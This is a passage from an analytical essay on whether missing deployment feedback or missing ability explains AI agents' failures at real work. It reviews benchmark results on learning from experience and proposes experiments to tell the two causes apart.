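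Naam is thus right that reliable performance at work lagged far behind the benchmark trend, but the lag is much smaller at 50 per cent success, where the horizon doubled about every five months. The estimate at 80 per cent is also fragile because it extrapolates from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. If OpenAI's October figure for the longer tasks had been 33 per cent instead of 35, the estimated horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this calculation leaves out his adjustment.

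The flatter line in October suggests that task length now explains less about which tasks fail. If 15 per cent of requests are too vague to complete or depend on a broken tool, an agent must succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Failures of that kind might have little to do with the model's ability or training data. Better models would then complete long tasks more often without lengthening the 80 per cent horizon very much.

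A more serious problem is that OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change. Suppose three quarters of the tasks are routine, and agents succeed at 80 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of unusual ones. The overall success rate is 65 per cent. The next model succeeds at 90 per cent of routine tasks and 40 per cent of unusual ones, so staff trust it with more unusual work, which now makes up half of its tasks. The overall success rate is still 65 per cent, even though the model is better at both kinds of task.

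OpenAI reported in September that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which could hide progress in this way. Grouping tasks by length solves only part of the problem, because a three-hour task can be routine or highly unusual. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the model if staff learn which jobs suit the agents and stop giving them the rest. OpenAI warns of such changes in its November figures, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company could check by saving a few hundred requests from March and giving the same ones to each new model.

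The success rate also doesn't fully measure how useful agents are. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. But according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, some work that looks finished turns out to need substantial correction by a person.

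OpenAI's research organisation is one of the last places where we would expect a shortage of feedback, and Reed already makes an exception for a laboratory's own kind of work. A large gap there therefore gives his feedback theory little support. It fits Patel's complaint about inefficient learning better, but it also fits the simpler view that the models aren't yet good enough.

### Tests with less tidy goals

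When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said it was unclear how the rapid growth in capabilities corresponded to real-world impact. As Witkin notes, METR also listed ways its tasks differed from real ones. A computer could score every task, agents never had to compete or cooperate with others, and few tasks penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. METR has been adding messier tasks to its tests.

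The November report by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said researchers needed to do much more of this work.

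These results agree with the prediction that progress is weaker where success is hard to score. They don't yet test whether the gap is growing, because that would require scoring several generations of models on the same judgement tasks. Models' failure to design a useful evaluation is also hard to attribute to a lack of customer feedback, because METR's staff know what they want from an evaluation and a model could learn a good deal about it from their published work.

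Another METR experiment gave models an open-ended goal with a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two before METR's test began. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 per cent improvement, though it calls this figure very uncertain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

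The maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70 per cent of the models' ideas, but many were not very original. Nobody needed to tell the models what the customer wanted, because the only aim was a shorter training time. The models struggled to find new ideas once other people had used up the obvious ones. Practice in the wider economy might help with that, but it isn't clear why it would help more than practice on other research problems.

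### What else could cause a gap?

Suppose an agent does very well on a test of business writing, but a charity's director sends back half of the grant applications it drafts. This may be because the agent's developer lacked the deployment feedback to learn what funders want, but there are at least four other possible reasons.

The goal may be hard to score. Funders decide months later and rarely explain why, so the developer can't easily reward the agent for a good application, even if it has thousands of them. This explanation is more likely if the agent does well on the parts of the job that a computer can check, such as adding up the budget, and badly on the rest. If it is right, the gap should close once the developer pays experienced fundraisers to build a reliable grader, even without any new customers.

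OpenAI's breakdown by type of task doesn't follow this pattern neatly. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and, according to the iXBT article, 72 per cent of those that involved answering technical questions. They succeeded at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, although a computer can check much of that code. The coding tasks may well have been longer or harder, so OpenAI would have to compare tasks of equal length before drawing a conclusion. Agents also succeeded at only 29 per cent of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models, so developers still need people for much of this work.

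Missing context is another possibility. The agent may write excellent applications but not know that this funder rejected the same project last year. If so, the same model should succeed without further training once it has that information. METR's comment about better prompting suggests that missing context explains some of the rejected code. Giving the models each project's written conventions and one round of comments would show how much.

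Slow adoption can make AI look less capable in economic statistics even if it does good work when people use it. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. If the charity let the agent write only thank-you letters, its income from grants wouldn't change. High success rates at organisations that use agents fully, along with little use elsewhere, would support this explanation. Slow adoption can't explain the failures at OpenAI, where researchers use agents all day. But it can cause a shortage of feedback, because a developer learns nothing about grant applications from a charity that won't let the agent write them.

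Finally, the agent may be unable to plan a convincing project. We would then expect it to fail even with a clear goal, all the relevant documents and an automatic score, as most of the models did in the speedrun. A model trained with more compute on the same data should do better, and should improve at many kinds of work together, including some it had received no feedback on.

To test whether a shortage of feedback is more likely than these other explanations, researchers would ideally compare two developers whose models have similar compute and test scores. One developer would train on corrections from staff at 200 charities, while the other would have no charities as customers. Each developer's next model would then use the same documents to write applications for charities that neither developer had worked with. If the first developer's model did better on these applications but not on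 other tasks, feedback would be the most likely cause. The closest comparison so far is METR's study of GPT-5 and Anthropic's models, which had similar test scores but wrote code of very different quality. However, METR had no record of what each company had learned from its programmers and customers.

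## Can models learn from their own experience?

Suppose the charity's director returns an application with the comment that this funder wants costs broken down by year. If the agent remembered this for every later application to that funder, its developer would not have to collect the comment, train on it and release a new model, though the charity would still need to tell the agent what was wrong. Patel expects this kind of learning on the job to be the next big breakthrough. The better models already are at it, the less a shortage of deployment feedback should hold them back.

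### Three places to keep a lesson

The simplest place to keep the director's comment is the current session. The model reads the comment before each reply (in-context learning), so it takes effect at once. The agent loses the comment when the session ends. A long session can also outgrow the amount of text the model can read. The harness then replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction), which may leave out the comment.

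An agent can also save notes in a file and read them at the start of later sessions. People can check and correct the file, and a newer model can use it too. But the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down, because a note such as "The funder disliked the budget" can be true and still be useless.

Finally, a training program can adjust the model's weights, so the lesson takes up no room in the session. This may suit skills that are hard to put into words, but today's methods usually need many examples, and an update can damage other skills. It may also still depend on the developer. Cursor, for example, runs the training when it updates Composer from live use.

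The main tests so far leave the weights alone, so they measure how well models learn from their sessions and notes.

### Thirty rounds of a board game

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would be unlikely to know it from training. One playthrough of the opening segment takes a person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

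Each agent played the game 10 or 30 times in a row. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and was told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count. The game restarted each time, so the agent could carry over only its notes and whatever remained of the session after compaction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

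The agents kept making the tactical mistake of taking too much damage ("fatigue"), which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and got 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight. Random play takes 3.5 fatigue per round and lasts about five rounds. The agents also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the best might score twice as much as the worst and they could have used most of their playthroughs to experiment.

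Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The guide supplied the lessons the models had failed to learn, and they still played far worse than the expert. More lessons of that kind would not have closed the gap, because the models were also bad at applying them. The guide was partly at fault, however, since a later one that Epoch AI wrote with a recommended deck and explicit steps helped more.

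### Newer models learn something

The July result is out of date. Epoch AI has since started comparing two kinds of run by the same model: one with eight practice playthroughs followed by two that count, and one with only the two that count. It takes the better of the two counted scores from each run, so the longer run gets no extra chances to be lucky, and the difference fairly measures what practice added.

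At the end of July, this difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other frontier models gained two to three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch AI also found that more capable models take better notes.

A high final score doesn't by itself show learning. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises the researcher's reports. The card bypasses much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's trial used it too, but Epoch AI has now banned it because it wants to measure more than the discovery of one trick. Finding such a trick could be valuable to an employer, but Astra may have spotted it simply by reading the cards rather than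 learning it through practice.

Some models' scores also depend heavily on memory settings. In August, Epoch AI varied the limit on how much text could build up before compaction. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The other three models changed by less than one objective. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, this setting changed scores by about as much as practice did for some frontier models, which gained two to three objectives.

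Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought the set-up made it harder for models to show what they could learn. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place, and it suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a test of how models perform as sold, but a low score can't show that a model would fail to learn with better software.

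### Progress on one long task

A much larger experiment appeared a week after EBR-bench and seemed to contradict it. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave five models 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks had taken human experts 57.2 hours on average. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours, and for about 38,000 hours in total.

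The agents got feedback from their own tests, which they could run as often as they liked, and from a hidden judge, which returned a score or a diagnosis when they submitted work. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When the judge's feedback showed that one part of the analysis was holding the score down, the agent concentrated on that part. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

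Individual tasks went in fits and starts, but the average best score across all of them followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the average best score after t hours, and S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. The agent reaches half of that ceiling after t_mid hours. The higher β is, the more the gain is concentrated in a short period around t_mid. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale.

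For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are a ceiling of 55 points, a t_mid of 0.8 hours and a β of 0.93. After two hours, (0.8/2)^0.93 is about 0.43, so the formula gives 55/1.43, or about 38.5 points, compared with a measured average of 39.0. After 12 hours, the formula gives 50.9, compared with a measured 51.3. Another 12 hours would add only about two points. GPT-5.5 has a higher fitted ceiling of 60 but a β of only 0.53, so its score rises more slowly and was still behind Opus after 12 hours, at 48.4.

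A curve of best scores can never go down, and even random attempts would sometimes raise it. Zhu and colleagues checked for this on 17 tasks by having Opus 4.8 either work for 12 hours without a break or make six separate two-hour attempts, keeping nothing from one attempt to the next. The continuous run reached 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts reached 36.1, so luck doesn't explain the whole rise.

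But the continuous run kept its files as well as its experience, so the agent could have scored higher by continuing unfinished work, even if it had learned nothing. The comparison can't show how much of the 6.9-point advantage came from learning.

The same problem affects the study's most striking claim, that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Zhu and colleagues measured how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models started at a similar level. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Choosing tasks with similar starting points was sensible, but a better programmer gets more out of the same error message, so the trend could reflect growing general ability as much as a separate ability to learn.

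### Why both results can be true

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took both tests, so the contrast must come from what the tests require. In EdgeBench, the agent improves one piece of work and can always return to its best version. In EBR-bench, it has to apply what it learned in one game to the next, after the board has been reset and only its notes and a summary are left. It also has to work out for itself which achievements count as objectives.

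The charity needs both abilities. An agent that revises one application through ten rounds of comments is doing something like an EdgeBench task. The director will also want the next application to need fewer rounds, which requires the kind of carry-over that EBR-bench measures. Only this carry-over would reduce the number of lessons that have to go back through the developer.

Some other evidence suggests that agents can carry over what they learn. MIT researchers let 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 explore a simulated desert island for 30 hours with no set goal, according to UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*. The agents then generally did better at assigned tasks than identical models that had never been there. Six of them had discovered that they could throw a block further by releasing it while jumping. The work had not been peer reviewed. The later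 tasks also involved the island, so the results show that agents can reuse knowledge of a place, but not that they would cope better with a new one.

EdgeBench's judge also made learning easier than it often is at work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that spent up to six days on research questions from two unpublished papers, with no automatic score. When the agents reviewed their own work, they found many of the faults that experts later raised. They responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, though they knew that an AI had written them. Two cases are very few, but these agents made little use of accurate feedback they already had.

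### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, falls between the two. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and then use what it learned on later levels of the same game. It doesn't have to remember anything once that game is over.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record score of 30.2 per cent on ARC Prize's benchmark (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Some of this increase came from a change in how the models kept their experience. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent only with a set-up called the Provider Adapter.

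ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much difference that set-up makes. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long sessions. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
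|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the same weights, scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Someone who saw only the Standard scores might have concluded that Astra needed more training on puzzle games, when it mostly needed a harness that preserved its train of thought.

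OpenAI had made the same point about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. Its overall score with these settings was 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has an interest in the set-up that gives its models higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the claim. The Standard harness remains the fairer way to compare companies, because it gives every model the same memory.

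With the adapter, Astra also learned from little experience. At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. This is a serious counterexample to any general claim that models need vastly more practice than people, but a narrow one, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

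We also don't know how much of the skill came from practice on similar games during training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic didn't explain Opus 5's jump, and considers targeted data and RL plausible causes. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that requires no exploration, but only 2.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at puzzles is evidently not enough for learning by trial and error. If developers taught the larger models to explore, they did so with RL environments or something similar, and those models may now need to learn less from users.

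### Agents that rewrite their own instructions or weights

Some builders have gone further than the standard tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent that carries updated weights from one ARC-AGI-3 game to the next and scored 63.1 per cent in May. Another, which rewrites its own memory, skills and basic instructions, scored 20.5 per cent in June. Both used the public games, which builders can study beforehand, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the companies' models on hidden games. Between them, the two agents use all three ways of keeping a lesson, but they differ from each other, so comparing their scores can't establish which way works best.

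In Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), agents ran a simulated amusement park seven times, and after each run software rewrote their strategy documents, keeping what had worked. The reward rose from 12,121 to 483,019, nearly fortyfold, with no change to any weights. This probably overstates how much the agents' judgement improved, because a park that reinvests its takings grows by compounding, so slightly better early decisions can multiply the final reward. Cognizant also sells the system, and with only one series of seven runs, luck could account for much of the gain. Even so, the result fits Epoch AI's finding that agents can now improve through notes, at least when a program can score their performance exactly.

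### What self-taught improvement would look like

If models supplied their own lessons, practice would raise their scores on new tasks by about as much as an expert's advice does. In an invented example, a model completes 8 of the 21 objectives without practice, 12 with notes from its own earlier games, and 16 with an expert's guide, so its notes help half as much as the guide. If the notes brought it to 15, the model would have little left to learn from the expert. In July 2026, models actually gained about zero objectives from their own notes and 2 to 3.5 from the first guide. A model that gained from neither would have a different problem, an inability to use the lessons it had.

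The notes should also help a fresh copy of the model. If the copy improves as soon as it reads them, the agent has written down something useful. If it doesn't, the original agent's higher score may have come from luck or from parts of the session it didn't record.

If models were getting better at learning from experience, their gains from practice would have to grow faster across generations than their first-attempt scores. In the July results from EBR-bench, newer models started higher but did not improve with practice, so their advantage came from something that happened before they began playing. Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives is the clearest sign of a change, but Epoch AI reports it for only one setting. A convincing trend would require results from several generations of models, on games that developers had not used for training in the meantime.

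Even then, the benefit would depend on how easily and safely an agent could practise. Opus 5.5 had eight games in which mistakes did no harm. An agent couldn't practise this way on work that nobody can replay, such as the lawsuit in Patel's example. It would have to learn from other people's cases, which somebody would have to supply.

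## What evaluation would tell missing feedback from missing ability?

An evaluation could give an agent cases from deployment and measure how much they help. If the agent still fails once it has the right lesson, it probably lacks something other than feedback.

Researchers have already run tests of this kind and have also trained small models with different amounts of usage data. Two other tests have only been proposed. One would compare how well a new model handles failures that users reported with how well it handles failures they didn't. The other would measure when failures are repaired relative to releases and pauses.

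### Give the model the lesson

Suppose a charity has collected 100 tasks that its agent failed. Someone who knows the work writes down the lessons a user would have given the agent about each type of task, such as that a certain funder wants costs broken down by year. This person doesn't see the 100 tasks, so the lessons can't contain their answers. The agent then attempts every task several times under each of four conditions. The success rates below are invented.

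| What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone, as before | 12% |
| The task and some irrelevant text | 12% |
| The task and public guides to grant writing | 25% |
| The task, the guides and the user's lesson | 60% |

The agent succeeds 12 per cent of the time when it just tries again, so that part of the improvement is luck. Public guides, which a developer could have found without any users, raise the success rate by 13 points, and the user's lesson raises it by another 35. The agent still fails 40 per cent of the time when it has all the information it needs, and those failures are more likely due to a lack of ability than to missing feedback.

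Reed would expect the user's lesson to help a lot in medicine or politics and little in programming. Someone who expects progress mainly from scale would predict that most failures would persist even with the lesson, and that a stronger model would succeed without it. Any customer or university with access to the model could run the test.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for supplying everything a model needs to know. It aims to measure execution, the ability to carry out a plan, separately from the ability to make one. The researchers supplied all the knowledge in a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and supplied the plan by giving the model a word at every turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −40, the total goes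 from 17 to −23.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time within 15 turns. Some decline is inevitable, because small errors accumulate. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

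H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long.

The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of a model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

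These failures can't have come from missing information. Larger models and more reasoning reduced them, and neither requires users. Sinha and colleagues think the failures on Apple's puzzles had the same cause, whereas Goedecke attributed those failures to the models' unwillingness to start. But adding up numbers is far simpler than most jobs, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also didn't test the models without the dictionary or the plan, so the study doesn't show how much a lesson helps.

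*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared performance with and without the information a task requires. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing knowledge very unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented drone system. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks. With them, ten models solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. The information was clearly necessary, but the models still failed most of the tasks when they had it.

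*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked whether the documents had left something out by tracing the requirements that answers had to meet back to the text. It found a basis in the supplied material for 95.5 per cent of the requirements and classed only 0.4 per cent as impossible to derive. On this evidence, the models of 2025 were often bad at using information they were given, which would also limit the value of feedback. Newer models may well be better.

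Lessons about how to do a job seem to help more. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without procedures written by people who knew the field. The procedures raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues explain this much as Reed would, by saying that models gain least in fields whose methods their training already covered well.

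The procedures could also make up for a weaker model. In the same harness, MiniMax M3 succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time with the procedures, slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did without them (51.5 per cent). But GPT-5.5 reached 67.3 per cent with the procedures, so they didn't remove the better model's advantage.

The main danger in this test is that a lesson may give the agent the answer, such as "enter −340 in the third box", instead of general guidance, such as "check whether the invoice is a credit note". Li and colleagues required each procedure to cover a whole class of problems and used automatic checks to reject any that contained expected outputs or commands copied from the solution. But their 16.6-point gain probably overstates how much procedures usually help, because they also rejected tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference.

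Extra text can also make agents perform worse. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested agents on 15 hacking challenges, three times each. They succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts without procedures and in 38 with a curated set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On one challenge, according to the paper, the longest set of lessons may have pushed the agent towards an unsuitable technique. Three attempts per condition are too few to confirm this, but the possibility is why a researcher should also test short lessons and irrelevant text.

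Even a large gain from a lesson doesn't show that the developer needed a user to supply it. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own procedures, the agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with none. By October 2026, software that improves procedures automatically was producing ones that helped. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Luna succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time without a procedure, 56.4 per cent with a human one and 60.7 per cent with an optimised one. The optimised procedures did far better in mathematics (92 per cent against 40), but the human ones were still better in finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Every task had an automatic score, so this is good evidence that developers can replace users where a computer can mark the work, and much weaker evidence elsewhere.

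### Compare reported and unreported failures

Putting a lesson in the prompt shows what the current model can do with that information. To find out whether user reports improve the next model, a developer would have to leave some of them out when building it. The experiment proposed below would do this.

A group of customers, or an auditor working for them, collects failures of the current model during ordinary work. They sort the failures by apparent cause and toss a coin for each cause. If it comes up heads, they report the failures with that cause to the developer in the usual way. Otherwise they keep them private. They then test the developer's next release on both the reported and the private failures.

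Suppose the old model succeeds at 20 per cent of the tasks in each group when it tries them again. The new model succeeds at 70 per cent of the reported ones and 35 per cent of the private ones. The reported group has gained 50 points and the private group 15, so the share of the gain that is specific to reporting is

(50 − 15) / 50 = 70%

This is 70 per cent of the improvement on the reported failures only. Most of the model's overall improvement may have nothing to do with these tasks.

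Other results would point to other explanations.

| Reported failures | Private failures | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 70% | 20% to 35% | The developer learned a lot from the reports |
| 20% to 70% | 20% to 65% | The model improved generally, or lessons from other users spread |
| 20% to 25% | 20% to 25% | The developer didn't use the reports, or couldn't |

Reed would predict the top row for work that the developer's staff don't do themselves. People who expect progress from scale would predict the middle row. The bottom row would fit Patel's view that developers can't learn efficiently from what they receive, but it would also fit a developer that never read its complaints, so the researchers would want to ask what happened to the reports.

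Regression to the mean can make a model look better when it hasn't changed. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks will fail about 400 of them on its first attempt. If it tries those 400 again, it will succeed at about 240. Someone who treated its first score on those 400 tasks as a baseline of zero would report a 60-point improvement.

The researchers can avoid this by running the old model again after choosing the failures, and using only the new attempts as the baseline. Small errors in the baseline can greatly change the share of the gain that is specific to reporting. If the true baseline in the example were 30 per cent instead of 20, the gains would be 40 and 5 points, and that share would be 87.5 per cent. The difference between the two groups would still be 35 points, so it is the safer figure to publish.

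**Leaked test items** can distort the result in either direction. For example, testing the old model on a private failure may send that failure to the developer's servers, where it could end up in the training data. The private group would then improve too much, and reporting would seem less useful than it was. To prevent this, the customers would need either a contract that bars the developer from keeping their requests or a copy of the model to run on their own computers.

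The reported group has the opposite problem, because the developer may train on the exact invoice a customer sent in, and the new model may have memorised it. The researchers should therefore write fresh tasks with the same cause, such as a credit note from another supplier. If the new model succeeded at 70 per cent of the original tasks but only 45 per cent of the fresh ones, the gain to compare would be 25 points, and the share specific to reporting would fall to 40 per cent.

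The coin controls for **unequal difficulty**, since the failures users notice and report may be easier to repair than the ones they miss. An accountant will spot a missing digit at once but may never find out that the agent chose a poor depreciation method. If researchers simply compared complaints with failures that experts discovered later, the model might improve faster on the complaints just because they were easier to repair. Choosing private failures with the same 20 per cent success rate wouldn't solve this, because two tasks can be equally hard for the old model and need very different repairs.

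The coin toss has to put all failures with the same cause in the same group. If one credit note failure is reported and another with the same cause is kept private, a proper repair will fix both, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that the report made no difference. Some fixes will still reach the private group, because other customers will report similar problems. The test therefore measures the value of these particular reports and tends to underestimate the value of all feedback together.

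With 200 unrelated failures in each group, a difference of 35 points would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If many of the failures shared a cause, the margin would be wider. The developer should not know which reports belong to the study, or it might give them special attention.

Outsiders could do all of this without seeing any training data, but they would learn only that reports contributed to the new model. If the developer had spent the same money on computing power, both groups might have risen to 80 per cent.

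### Vary the data and the compute

To call feedback a bottleneck, we need to know how much a little more of each input would improve the model. The only direct way to find out is to train several versions from the same base model, including none, half or all of the user data in the training that prepares it for use. The developer then repeats each run with more compute and tests every version on real work that none of them has seen. Here are some invented scores out of 100.

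| Data from users | Today's compute | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 41 |
| Half | 52 | 54 |
| All | 58 | 62 |

Feedback contributes 18 points at today's level of compute. Doubling the feedback data, from half to all of it, adds 6 points, while doubling compute adds 4 points to the version with all the data. Feedback seems to be the scarcer input.

But that depends on what each doubling costs. Suppose doubling compute costs $100 million, and collecting and processing twice as much feedback costs $300 million. Compute then costs $25 million a point and feedback costs $50 million. The developer should buy compute, and feedback is not the bottleneck, even though the model would be much worse without it. If doubling feedback cost only $60 million, or $10 million a point, the developer should buy feedback instead, and feedback would be the bottleneck.

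The next doubling of feedback would probably add fewer than 6 points, since the first half of the data added 12 and the second half only 6. The data for that doubling doesn't exist yet, so the developer would have to estimate the gain from the trend, ideally using more than three amounts of data.

The table also shows that compute helps more when there is more feedback. Doubling compute adds 1 point with no feedback, 2 with half the feedback and 4 with all of it. This happens when the elasticity of substitution in the earlier formula is low, meaning that one input can't easily replace the other. If compute helped just as much without feedback, a developer with few users could reach the frontier by buying more compute.

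Testing Patel's view requires a further comparison, in which the developer changes the learning method but keeps the data and compute the same. If a better method scored 58 points with half the data, developers would have lacked sample efficiency. Reed would expect the method to make little difference in fields where the data contain no examples of the work.

Singh and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena data is a partial precedent, but it didn't vary compute, and the Arena data replaced other training examples. A new experiment should state how it handles this displacement. If the version without user data trains on fewer examples, it may do worse just because it had less training data. If the developer fills the gap with tasks from paid experts, the experiment compares the value of user data with that of expert tasks, which is usually what a company deciding where to spend its money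 wants to know.

The hardest part is deciding which data came from users. Ratings and conversations are easy to label. A practice task that an engineer wrote after reading a complaint looks like any other, unless someone recorded the reason. Lessons from users may also have reached the base model through AI-written web pages. Removing only the labelled data would leave these lessons in place and make feedback seem less valuable than it is.

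Only a frontier developer could run the experiment at full scale, because nobody else has the data. Universities could run it with small models and public conversations. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of an algorithm can depend heavily on scale, and the value of feedback may too. As a compromise, the developer could test several smaller models of different sizes and check whether the pattern changes with model size.

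### Time the repairs around releases and pauses

Researchers could also use the delays in product rollouts, since developers rarely give a product to everyone on the same day. For each type of failure, they would record when a user first reported it and when a publicly available model first handled new examples of it reliably. They would also note whether the developer changed the model's weights or only the harness.

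Suppose a developer offers an agent to accountants in January and to pharmacists in July. If problems get fixed because users report them, the pharmacists' problems should disappear about six months after the accountants'. If they get fixed through general improvements in the model, both groups' problems should disappear when a stronger model arrives.

The main confound is that developers choose where to release first. They may begin with accountants because the model is already better at accounting, or because accountants pay more. Delays that the developer didn't choose are more informative. If a regulator holds up the product in one country, reports about that country's tax forms will arrive late for reasons unrelated to how hard the forms are.

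A still better comparison uses the date when the developer stops adding data to a training run. Only failures that users report before that date can influence the next model, but those first reported a week before it and a week after it are probably about equally hard to repair. If the next model fixes 45 per cent of the failures first reported in the two weeks before the cutoff and 20 per cent of those from the two weeks after, the reports probably caused the gap. The researchers would need the exact date, and would have to test the model without any harness changes the developer made later.

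Pauses in deployment are harder to interpret because a gain in something else may offset the loss of feedback, as with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers would learn more by checking whether model failures get fixed more slowly in work that only customers do, but as quickly as before in programming.

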